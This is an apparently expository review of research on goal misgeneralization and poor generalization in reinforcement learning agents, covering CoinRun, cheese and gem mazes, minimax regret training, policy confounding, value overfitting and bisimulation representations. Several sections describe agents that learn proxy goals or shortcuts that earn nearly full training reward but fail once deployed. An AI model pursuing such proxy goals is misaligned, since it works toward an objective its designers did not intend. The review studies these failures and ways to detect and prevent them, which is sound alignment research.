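Suppose an agent has learned to find a yellow line using only the green channel. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it can't see the line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the agent sees both objects and may go to the line. If it does, it will seem to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, even though it followed the same rule in both.

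When the researchers had agents choose between a green line and a red line, the agents split roughly evenly. Their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how the same agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference comes largely from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. That choice does not explain the other 44% of the variation. One agent, for example, chose the green line over the red line but the red line over the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape.

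The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and compared their choices in 11 tests. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Each test used 1,000 levels, so chance in the choice of levels can't explain this result. However, the true rate is hard to estimate from a single case, and the researchers searched many measurements for oddities. Still, someone who trained only a few agents could easily miss this behaviour.

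*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite ranking, with shape counting for more than colour. The researchers trained 298 agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach one object, or two different objects in successive stages. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a single score. These scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The training reward did not require this consistency. The result supports the idea that a behavioural goal can be a useful description even in situations the agent has never met.

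Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In the simplest case, training on an object with features x gives another object, x′, a share of the original's value:

v(x′) / v(x) = x′ᵀMx / xᵀMx

Here M is a table of similarities between shapes and colours, estimated from the agents' choices. In the model, xᵀMx is 12.6 for a red cross, and the corresponding figures are 7.9 for a blue cross (63% of the red cross's value) and 3.1 for a red ring (25%). Shape therefore matters much more than colour in this case. But for an agent trained on a blue diamond, the same table gives a blue ring 48% and a red diamond only 41%, so colour matters slightly more. Shape matters more on average in these mazes, but not for every object, because the network responds strongly to crosses and much less to diamonds.

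After a second stage of training on a new object, agents also still favoured features of the earlier goal object, even features the new one lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more, and they learned to value the new object's other feature less than they otherwise would have.

The two studies used different networks, images and objects, so they don't contradict each other directly. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. This is a weakness because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that seeds matter a lot, although averaging over many different training histories partly makes up for it. Neither study supports a general rule about which property an agent will treat as the object's identity. Designers who care which property it is need training levels in which the properties don't always occur together.

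### Did the agent get the goal wrong, or was the task ambiguous?

Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in training, so the designers never told the agent which goal they meant. One could therefore object that the agent's goal is not wrong. Koch and colleagues agree that the training levels could not settle which goal was intended. They see this ambiguity as the central problem, since more realistic tasks are also likely to contain cues that track the reward until something changes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma showing that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

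In the essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares objects to the word "misgeneralization". Evolution selected primates for passing on their genes, but he argues that primates who invent condoms were never pursuing a concept of genetic fitness, so they haven't misgeneralized one. Likewise, one could say that the CoinRun agent never had the goal of getting the coin. A commenter added that the word suggests there is some natural, correct way to generalize. Others defended the term, replying that "mis" refers to what the programmer intended, as when someone says that a program behaved incorrectly, and that the "goal" is only a description that predicts behaviour.

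That defence seems right, but if "wrong" means only "not what the designers intended", then a test like the gem maze reveals a network's bias rather than an error. The objection is weaker once training includes some levels in which the intended goal earns more reward than its substitute. The task is then no longer ambiguous, so if agents still pursue the substitute, their behaviour must have another cause.

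### Training on levels that expose the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In one of their environments, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose reward in it by pursuing the substitute goal, here the corner. They use α for the share of these levels in training.

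Rare distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out a policy that always goes to the corner. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of levels are distinguishing, this policy is optimal on ordinary levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below that of the best policy. Real training only finds policies within some margin ε of the best. If α is 1% and ε is 2%, the corner policy is within that margin. It can still do very badly later if most levels have the cheese elsewhere.

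The proposed remedy is to train on levels where the agent has the most to gain. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′.

In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret while the agent learns to reduce it. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has at most ε regret on any mix of levels, including mixes that rarely or never came up in training. This guarantee assumes the adversary can find or build every relevant level.

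Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed distribution, with two adversarial methods. One stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits those levels. The agents received a grid of true-or-false values instead of an image, which makes objects easy to tell apart. The researchers then tested the agents on distinguishing levels, without training them further.

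Ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization in the corner maze and a version of keys and chests until about 10% of training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In a third environment, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods generalized correctly at 1%. The reward already favoured the cheese over the corner at that share, but ordinary training still didn't produce agents that pursued the cheese, so a completely ambiguous reward can't explain every case. The thresholds also show that the 2% result from CoinRun doesn't carry over to other games.

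ACCEL did best when it could calculate the regret exactly, generalizing correctly in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But this required a program that solves each level, which designers of more complicated environments usually won't have. The practical alternative treats the highest return the agent has achieved on a level as the best possible. In keys and chests, this made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible return stayed too low and the adversary passed over the levels that mattered.

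Even with good estimates, the adversary cannot select a distinguishing level if none ever comes up. ACCEL succeeded in that situation only when its edits could create such levels. The reward also has to be right on these unusual levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning can stall once the agent has reached the best possible bound on its regret. The adversary then keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible, even if the agent could still improve elsewhere. The paper's modified method continues to learn.

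Designers who can't train on the levels that would expose a wrong goal can still try to detect it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses decision trees as policies, so that people can read the rules and spot an unintended goal that might go unnoticed in an ordinary network. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) lets CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved performance, but agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the CoinRun failure begins in the encoder, and changing only the later layers would not be enough to make the agent look for the coin.

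## Why does training on few configurations produce policies that break?

Training on few configurations produces fragile policies for four known reasons. First, the training levels don't separate the intended goal from a substitute. The CoinRun agents, for example, ran past the coin because ignoring it had never reduced their reward in training. Second, an agent's own habits can create misleading cues that no designer put there. Third, learning to estimate values can make the encoder store details specific to individual levels. Fourth, a policy that is perfect on every training level can still be a poor choice on a new one. A better encoder would help with some of these problems but not all.

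### Many policies earn the same return

Training ranks policies only by the return they earn on the training configurations. Suppose an agent trains on 100 episodes, each worth 1 point for success and 0 for failure, and a shortcut works in 98 of them. The shortcut's mean return is 0.98, at most 0.02 below that of the intended rule. The 98 episodes reward both equally, so only the other two give the agent a reason to prefer the intended rule.

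This small advantage can vanish if the intended rule is harder to learn:

| Policy | Mean return in training | Mean return once the cue stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.98 | 0 |
| Intended rule, learned perfectly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intended rule, with mistakes in 3% of episodes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An agent that looks for a small coin but misses it 3% of the time earns less reward than one that always runs right. Training therefore favours the shortcut of running right, even though it fails completely later.

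As in the corner maze, training can settle on such a shortcut when α, the share of levels that penalise it, is no larger than the margin of error ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that if β is the share of such levels after deployment, and C is the amount the shortcut can lose on each, then some policy within the margin of error in training loses more than βC after deployment. For example, with α and ε both at 2%, β at 90% and C at 0.8, a policy that loses at most 0.02 in training can lose more than 0.72 after deployment. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

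An agent can even recover the missing 2% without learning the intended rule. If the 100 episodes take place on 100 fixed levels, it only has to memorise what to do on the two exceptions. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) showed how much agents can memorise. The agents moved through grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones, for a maximum of 2.1 points per maze. In one experiment, the researchers gave each object a positive or negative reward at random. An object kept its reward when the same maze was repeated, but its appearance did not predict the reward in other mazes.

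The only way to score well in that experiment is to memorise each maze. The best agents still averaged 2.0 points on 1,000 training mazes and 1.2 points on 10,000, but scored slightly below zero on new mazes. Networks of this size can therefore store hundreds of exceptions to a rule, and a high training return does not show that they have learned a rule.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one on ordinary mazes, where each type of object always has the same reward. With 1,000 training mazes, both networks scored the full 2.1 points in training, but on new mazes the convolutional network scored 2.0 and the fully connected one 1.6. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, which suits a game where an object is worth the same wherever it stands. Because both policies scored the same in training, the network's design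 determined which one the agent learned.

### The agent's own habits create misleading cues

The misleading cue came from the computer-controlled opponent in Pong and from the level generator in CoinRun. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe misleading cues that come from the agent's own behaviour, a problem they call policy confounding.

Their main example is a small maze with two corridors leading to two goals, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that tells it which goal to reach. The signal then disappears, but the agent can remember it. The right goal earns +1, the wrong one −1, and every step costs 0.1. Training then goes through these stages:

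1. At first the agent moves almost at random. It enters the upper corridor as often after a purple signal as after a green one, so it has to remember the signal to pick the right goal.
2. It discovers the shortest routes, which are the upper corridor for green and the lower corridor for purple.
3. From then on, it is in the upper corridor only when the signal was green. Its location is enough to pick the right goal, and remembering the signal earns nothing extra.
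4. Training continues on these two routes, and the network stops using the signal.

The agent's incentive to remember the signal is the reward it would lose by ignoring it. Suppose a fraction q of visits to the upper corridor follow a purple signal. An agent that ignores the signal and always heads for the green goal from there gets −1 instead of +1 on those visits, an average loss of 2q. Under random movement, q is 0.5 and the loss is 1. When q falls to 0.01, the loss is only 0.02, and when the agent never enters the corridor after a purple signal, the loss is zero. This is the same as the 2% problem, except that the agent's own behavior has made the exceptions rare.

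To test for the habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one corridor into the other. An agent that saw the green signal then ends up in the lower corridor, where it habitually goes to the purple goal. If a route takes eight moves and the reward at the goal replaces the last step's penalty, the agent's return drops from +0.3 to −1.7. Apart from the ice, the maze, signal and goals are unchanged, and the agent visited the same cells early in training.

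The researchers trained ten agents with PPO. Their return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled into their routes. To check the cause, the researchers replaced the green signal with purple in an agent's memory, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much its action probabilities moved. At the end of the upper corridor, the swap had a large effect after 10,000 training steps but none by 100,000. The agent had learned to use the signal and then lost the ability. The measurement doesn't show whether the early layers dropped the signal or the later ones stopped using it, because it covers only the final action probabilities.

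In formal terms, a representation is Markov if it contains enough to predict the next reward and the next state everywhere in the environment. For this maze, that takes the signal and the location. A representation is π-Markov if it is sufficient in the states that a particular policy π visits, and once the agent follows its two routes, location alone will do. The difference shows up when someone intervenes. Let L be the agent's location:

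reward when the agent's own policy brings it to L = green goal: +1

reward under do(L = green goal): +1 or −1, depending on the signal

The "do" operator, which comes from the study of causation, means placing the agent at the goal regardless of how it would normally have got there. Ordinary training estimates only the first quantity, because it learns from the states the agent reaches by following its policy.

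The problem can also arise without memory. In another test maze, the agent sees its row and column at every step. Its preferred route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row number, and it fails when an obstacle forces it into a lower row.

More varied experience reduces the damage. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, kept performing optimally on the icy maze when the store held 100,000 steps. When the store held only the latest 10,000 steps, its performance fell because nearly all of them came from the same two routes. Letting it take a random action 10% of the time restored its performance. Overriding 20% of PPO's actions at random also worked in this maze, but not in one where the agent has to pick up a key before walking to a door.

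Suau and colleagues built these mazes to illustrate the theory and do not estimate how common the problem is in larger environments. They cite earlier reports of agents that used a game's timer or background clouds to tell how far they had progressed. *Breaking Habits* (2025), which examines whether a different training target could discourage such habits, lists five studies with evidence of policy confounding. A related problem affects world models, networks that learn to predict what happens next. According to *Deep SPI* (2025), a model trained on an agent's usual trajectories can make false predictions about unusual ones, and a policy that relies on those predictions can be worse than the one it replaced.

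### Value estimates need facts about individual levels

PPO and similar methods estimate the value of each state during training to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. The policy and the value estimate usually share an encoder. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) argues that this sharing makes policies worse on new levels, because estimating value accurately often requires more information than choosing a good action.

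Their example is Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always somewhere to the right and earns 10 points. Two levels begin with the agent, the bombs and the platform in matching positions, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The right action is the same in both. However, a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second, so the opening scenes have different values. With a discount of 0.99, these are

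10 × 0.99²³ ≈ 7.9 and 10 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 6.1.

The agent can't see how long a level is. If its features are the same for both scenes, its best single value estimate is about 7.0, with a squared error of about 0.83 on each. It can remove that error by learning to associate the black background with a short level and the blue background with a long one. The value loss therefore trains the encoder to keep information about the background, which has no effect on the game. The policy uses the same features and can come to depend on this information, but the link between background and level length is different on a new level.

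The strength of this pressure depends on the discount. At 0.999, which CoinRun's designers used, the two values would be 9.77 and 9.52, and a single estimate for both would have a squared error of only about 0.02. Levels also differ in how often the agent dies on them, which would widen the differences in value.

Raileanu and Fergus looked for the effect by training PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of two games, Plunder and Maze. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new ones but had a larger value loss at the end of training. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since more levels would make values harder to memorise and policies more general even if neither affected the other.

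Changing the network gives a more direct test. In a method called DAAC, a separate network estimates values, and the policy network predicts advantages instead. An advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the state, q(s, a) − v(s). In the Ninja example, standing still for one step and then playing on has an advantage of −0.079 in the short level and −0.061 in the long one. These advantages differ by about 0.018, whereas the values differ by 1.8, so recognising the level improves the policy network's predictions far less.

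Across the 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels each, DAAC scored 31% higher than PPO on the training levels and 62% higher on new ones. The gain was larger on new levels, as expected if the shared encoder caused overfitting. The researchers also tested two partial versions of DAAC on four of the games. One predicted advantages but kept a single shared network, and the other separated the networks but still trained the policy network to predict values. Both did worse than DAAC, so the benefit comes from removing the value loss from the policy's encoder and not just from estimating values more accurately.

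Splitting the network in two would not be enough. Raileanu and Fergus cite an earlier experiment in which fully separate networks learned much more slowly and made no progress on many games. The policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, and the value loss helps the encoder learn useful features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that separate policy and value networks specialise in different kinds of information. The policy benefited from training objectives that favour features common to all levels. The value network also influenced which experience the agent collected, so separating the encoders does not make the two networks independent.

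In this case, the representation fails because it retains too much information. An encoder that preserved every detail of the image would also preserve the background.

### The best policy in training can be a bad bet elsewhere

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a problem that remains even when the training levels are unambiguous and the agent has mastered them. In its example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a map at the entrance that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map perfectly in the zoos where it trains, so training favours map reading. But if it reads only 80% of maps correctly in new zoos, looking through the windows would have worked better.

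The map contains all the necessary information, unlike the observation in the hidden-goal grid, but the robot hasn't trained on enough maps to learn how to read a new one. The otters' location is therefore partly hidden from the robot, even though the map shows it.

Ghosh and colleagues express this with probabilities. Let D be everything the agent has experienced in training. Many environments M are consistent with D, and the distribution P(M | D) states how likely each one is. A policy's expected return in the test is its average over them:

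J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

This is the same as playing a game that secretly picks one of the possible environments at the start of each episode. Such a game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), because the agent can't see which environment was picked. Ghosh and colleagues call their version an epistemic POMDP, because the partial observability comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. The policy with the highest J(π) is the best one to use in the test. It may need memory or randomness even if the real environment requires neither, and it may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments.

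A guessing game shows why. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. It has learned the answers for the training pictures, so it never needs a second guess on those. Suppose that on a new picture the chances are 80% for "shirt", 15% for "coat" and 5% for "dress".

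| Policy | Average points lost on the new picture |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 4.0 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the square roots of the chances | 1.3 |
| Try "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.25 |

The first policy loses 20 points whenever the item is not a shirt. The second is roughly the best an agent without memory can do, and the third is the best overall. All three could score perfectly in training. Ghosh and colleagues ran a version of this game with a standard set of clothing pictures, and DQN learned the first policy: when its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step. Variants that switched to random guessing or worked through the alternatives did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

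The researchers then designed LEEP, a method that accounts for some of this uncertainty. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them so that an action can still be chosen if any of the four favours it. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained network's. LEEP avoided this decline. Its estimate of the uncertainty is crude because it relies on only four policies. Some of its gains may also come from combining several networks, since a plain group of policies without the penalty improved on PPO too, though less than LEEP did.

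Adding memory helps only if training rewards the agent for using it well. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports that memory helped agents trained to explore in Maze and Jumper when they had 200 training levels. But in the same two games, memory made agents trained on the game's own reward do worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

A more recent result fits the argument about randomness, at least in some games. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight games. He tested them on new levels both by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities, as in training, and by always taking the most probable action. In Miner, sampling scored 5.93, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 scored by an agent that chose actions at random.

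One plausible explanation is that always taking the most probable action keeps the agent repeating a failed move, like the agent that keeps guessing "shirt". However, Keshari did not isolate the cause, and taking the most probable action worked better in FruitBot and BossFight. The agents had also trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount, so many of their preferences between actions may have been close to arbitrary.

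This kind of failure limits what auxiliary objectives can do. A better encoder could raise the robot's accuracy on new maps from 80% to above 95%, where map reading becomes the right choice. If it can't, the robot needs a policy that copes with its own mistakes, and changing only the features would not produce one.

### How many training levels close the gap?

All four explanations predict that agents trained on more levels will do better on new ones. Researchers tested this in several environments between 2018 and 2020, always without further training on the new levels. In the simplest mazes used by Zhang and colleagues, agents with convolutional networks earned the full 2.1 points on their training mazes, however many there were. On new mazes, they earned −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

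In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun for this purpose, along with RandomMazes, a game in which the agent sees only the area around it. They trained PPO agents on sets of levels of different sizes, for 256 million steps each. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents using the better of the paper's two main networks.

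| Game | Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| CoinRun | 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| CoinRun | 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| CoinRun | 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| CoinRun | 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| CoinRun | 8,000 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 0.8 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 | 92.1% | 68.1% | 24.0 |
| RandomMazes | 16,000 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 11.7 |
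| RandomMazes | 64,000 | 98.6% | 97.7% | 0.9 |

The number of training levels needed depends heavily on the game, and also on the network. After training on 4,000 CoinRun levels, agents with an older, smaller network still solved only 78% of new levels, compared with 90% of their training levels.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games, training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain point, adding levels often raised training scores too, whereas in supervised learning more data usually makes a training set harder to fit. The researchers suggest that a large set of levels contains enough easy ones to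 teach skills that help with the harder ones. Wider networks also did better on new levels, despite their greater capacity to memorize.

In another experiment relevant to the Atari failures, they trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode. Atari games work in much the same way. In most games the agents got good at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. An agent's Atari score can therefore rise for millions of steps without the agent learning a skill that would work in a new maze.

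Randomness during training is at best a partial substitute for new levels. Zhang and colleagues made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, or started the agent from random positions. Both measures helped only a little on new mazes, and the agents could still memorise random rewards. Using these measures as a test did not reveal the problem either, because agents that failed on new mazes still scored well on disturbed versions of the old ones. In CoinRun, by contrast, random actions improved results on new levels more than any of the standard methods for reducing overfitting. Randomness may be only a partial substitute because it makes an agent less dependent on its usual route but does not change the walls and objects in each level.

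Longer training can't make up for having too few training levels. In Keshari's 2026 experiments, agents trained on 200 levels of Heist for 8 million steps scored 2.88 on new levels, no better than random play, which scored 3.15. When Keshari extended training to 25 million steps, the score on the training levels reached 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but the score on new levels did not improve.

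### New levels have to contradict the cue

Cobbe and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents on an unlimited supply of levels. Each agent saw about 2 million different levels and solved 98% of new ones, with no gap between training and test performance. But the coin was at the far right in every level, and later experiments that moved it found that agents trained on 100,000 such levels ran past it. Adding levels taught the agents to handle new obstacles and backgrounds, which varied, but not whether to follow the coin or go right, since both led to the same place in every level.

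The number of informative levels is the total multiplied by the share that contradict the cue. If 2% do, a set of 200 levels contains about four exceptions, which a network can easily memorise, and a set of 10,000 contains about 200. The shortcut still loses only 2% of the return in the larger set, but learning the intended rule becomes easier relative to memorising every exception. If no levels contradict the cue, enlarging the set adds no exceptions.

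The same reasoning applies to the other three mechanisms, although what has to vary is different in each:

- **Habits** weaken only if new levels, starting positions or disturbances send the agent along different routes. Thousands of two-corridor mazes would not help if the agent still took the upper corridor after every green signal.
- **Value estimates** lose their hold on backgrounds when the same background appears in both short and long levels. If the game's designers used blue only for long levels, the encoder would have a reason to keep the colour however many levels there were.
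- **Uncertainty** shrinks if the new levels resemble the ones in the test. More maps in the same style would help the robot read maps in that style, but perhaps not a map that marks the otters differently.

An agent can also have a small generalization gap while relying on a cue that would fail in other conditions. Both Cobbe studies generated their training and test levels with the same program, so any cue that held throughout training also held in the test, and an agent that relied on it would show no gap. Detecting this reliance requires a test that deliberately breaks the cue.

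## What must a representation contain for behaviour to carry over?

For behaviour to carry over, a representation must keep the differences between observations that affect which action is right, and drop the others. If the encoder gives the same features to two observations that need different actions, the agent will get at least one of them wrong. If it gives different features to observations that need the same action, the agent may have to learn that action separately for each, and may fail on those it hasn't seen. Researchers also measure how features are arranged, such as how many are active at once, but these measurements don't show which differences matter.

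### When two states count as alike

Bisimulation, an idea from the 1980s, gives an exact answer for a single task. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, build on a version for Markov decision processes. Two states s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar if both of these conditions hold for every action a:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

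P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G of bisimilar states

Two states are alike, regardless of how they look, when each action earns the same reward in both and is equally likely to lead to each group of alike states.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of six cells. The left three form room A, the right three form room B, and a door joins them. Each room has a charger in the cell furthest from the door. The robot can move "in", away from the door, or "out", towards it. From a cell beside the door, "out" takes it into the other room. Reaching either charger earns a reward of +1 and ends the episode.

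The two cells beside the door are bisimilar. From either one, "in" leads to a middle cell, "out" leads to the other door cell, and neither move earns a reward. The two middle cells are bisimilar as well. An encoder could therefore discard which room the robot is in without reducing the robot's reward. Discarding it would even help, because a policy learned only in room A would then also work in room B.

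This yes-or-no rule is too strict for most purposes, since a reward difference of 0.001 is enough to separate two states. The bisimulation metric replaces it with a distance:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [ (1 − c) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c W(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a)) ]

- **The reward term** is the difference in immediate reward.
- **W**, the Wasserstein distance, compares where the action leads. It is the lowest cost of turning one distribution over next states into the other, where moving probability between two states costs the distance d between them.
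- **The constant c**, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts relative to the immediate reward.
- **The maximum** means that a single action with different consequences is enough to separate two states.

Because d appears on both sides, we can compute it by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. With c = 0.9, the two door cells in the example are at distance 0, and a door cell and a middle cell are at distance 0.19. Of that 0.19, 0.1 comes from the reward for moving "in", which is 0 from one cell and 1 from the other, and 0.09 comes from the difference in what follows.

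The metric is useful because it limits how far values can differ. If c is at least as large as the discount, then

|V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₂)| ≤ d(s₁, s₂) / (1 − c),

where V\* is the value under the best policy. States at distance zero have equal value, so a value head loses nothing if the encoder merges them.

### Training an encoder to match the metric

Computing the metric directly from images is impractical, partly because of the maximum over actions. Zhang and colleagues instead trained an encoder so that distances between features approximate it, in a method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). The method draws pairs of observations from the agent's stored experience and minimises

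J = ( ‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W(P̂₁, P̂₂) )²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two observations, and ‖z₁ − z₂‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between them. The agent received rewards r₁ and r₂. A model trained alongside the encoder predicts the next features, P̂₁ and P̂₂. Suppose two images show a robot in the same pose in front of different backgrounds. Their features are 3.0 apart, the rewards are equal, and the predicted next features are 1.0 apart. With γ = 0.99 the target distance is 0.99, so training with this loss moves the features closer together.

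Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots that learn from images to walk, run or spin an object. On plain backgrounds, a method that trains by reconstructing images generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC kept its performance while the other methods began to decline, and with natural videos as the background, DBC did substantially better than the others. The researchers also tested agents trained with the circles on the videos, without further training, and concluded that the encoder had learned to ignore the background whatever it contained.

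In a more realistic driving simulator, DBC agents covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 metres for agents with no representation objective and 107 for agents using DeepMDP, another method that predicts its own features. However, the DeepMDP agents had milder crashes, and each method had only three training runs.

The approach has known weaknesses. Echchahed and Castro explain that when rewards are rare, most early experience looks equally unrewarding, so the encoder can wrongly give different states nearly identical features. Features can also grow without limit. Later methods constrain their size and add a second task, predicting which action led from one state to the next. *MICo* (2021) replaced the metric with a related measure that drops earlier methods' assumptions about how states change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust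 Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual metric defines reward differences too loosely and fixes in advance their weight relative to differences in the next state. Their version adjusts that weight during training.

The definition covers every state the environment could be in, but the loss compares only observations the agent has seen. In CoinRun, the true metric separates a level with the coin at the end from the same level with the coin halfway along. If the coin never moves in training, the loss never compares such a pair, so it does not train the encoder to keep the coin's position. DBC also compares only the actions the agent took, so it may merge states that would differ if the agent behaved differently.

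### What a second goal changes

Now suppose the robot has to fetch a parcel that lies where room B's charger stood. Reaching it earns +1 and ends the episode, and the far end of room A becomes an ordinary cell. With a discount of 0.9, the best moves and values are:

| Starting cell | Either charger | Parcel in room B |
|---|---|---|
| Room A, middle | in, 1.00 | out, 0.73 |
| Room A, by the door | in, 0.90 | out, 0.81 |
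| Room B, by the door | in, 0.90 | in, 0.90 |
| Room B, middle | in, 1.00 | in, 1.00 |

The distance between the two door cells was 0 for the chargers and is 0.14 for the parcel. An encoder that learned to ignore which room the robot is in gives both cells the same features, although the robot now needs to move "out" at the door in room A and "in" at the door in room B. When it moves "out" from room A, it reaches room B, gets the same features, moves "out" again, and returns to room A.

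From the four starting cells in the table, a robot that knows its room earns 0.86 on average. With the merged features and no memory, the best fixed rule is to always move "in", which earns 0.475 and never fetches the parcel from room A. Choosing moves at random with the best possible probabilities raises this only to about 0.49. Training a new value head on the frozen features would not help, because the head could not give the two door cells different values.

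Merging the two rooms therefore lets the robot carry its skill from room A to room B for the first goal, but stops it from reaching the second. No encoder can be ideal both for transferring the first skill and for reaching the second goal. An encoder that records which room the robot is in works for either goal, but a robot trained only in room A may then have to learn about room B separately.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a bisimulation representation can serve a new reward if that reward depends only on factors that causally affect the original one, now or later, because the representation keeps all of those factors. They froze an encoder trained on walking and successfully trained new policies for standing and running on its features. These tasks favour transfer because all three depend on how the body moves. The researchers point out that the same encoder would not serve a robot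 that had to pick up objects, since objects do not affect the reward for walking and the encoder would leave them out.

One option is to treat two states as alike only if they are alike for every goal the agent might face, but this requires knowing the goals in advance. Another is to remove the reward from the definition. Echchahed and Castro describe a variant that replaces the reward term with one that reflects what the agent can control. The robot can change its room, so this variant should keep the room but still drop clouds and background videos. It would also drop things the agent can't influence but must respond to, unless the transition term preserves them.

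### A maze network that tracks the cheese

A representation can hold the right information without the agent acting on it. The best-studied case is the cheese maze, in which agents ran to the top right corner after the cheese had moved. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the original networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 region at the top right.

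This network still reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. It was more likely to reach the cheese when it was close. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although in a maze only the steps affect the return.

About halfway through the network, its output consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels whose activity marked the position of the cheese, including positions where it had never been in training. They then tested whether the agent used this information:

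1. **Swapping the channels.** They replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese in that maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the splitting square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.
2. **Editing one number.** In channel 55, they set one of the 256 numbers to +5.5, as if the cheese were at the matching place. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese.
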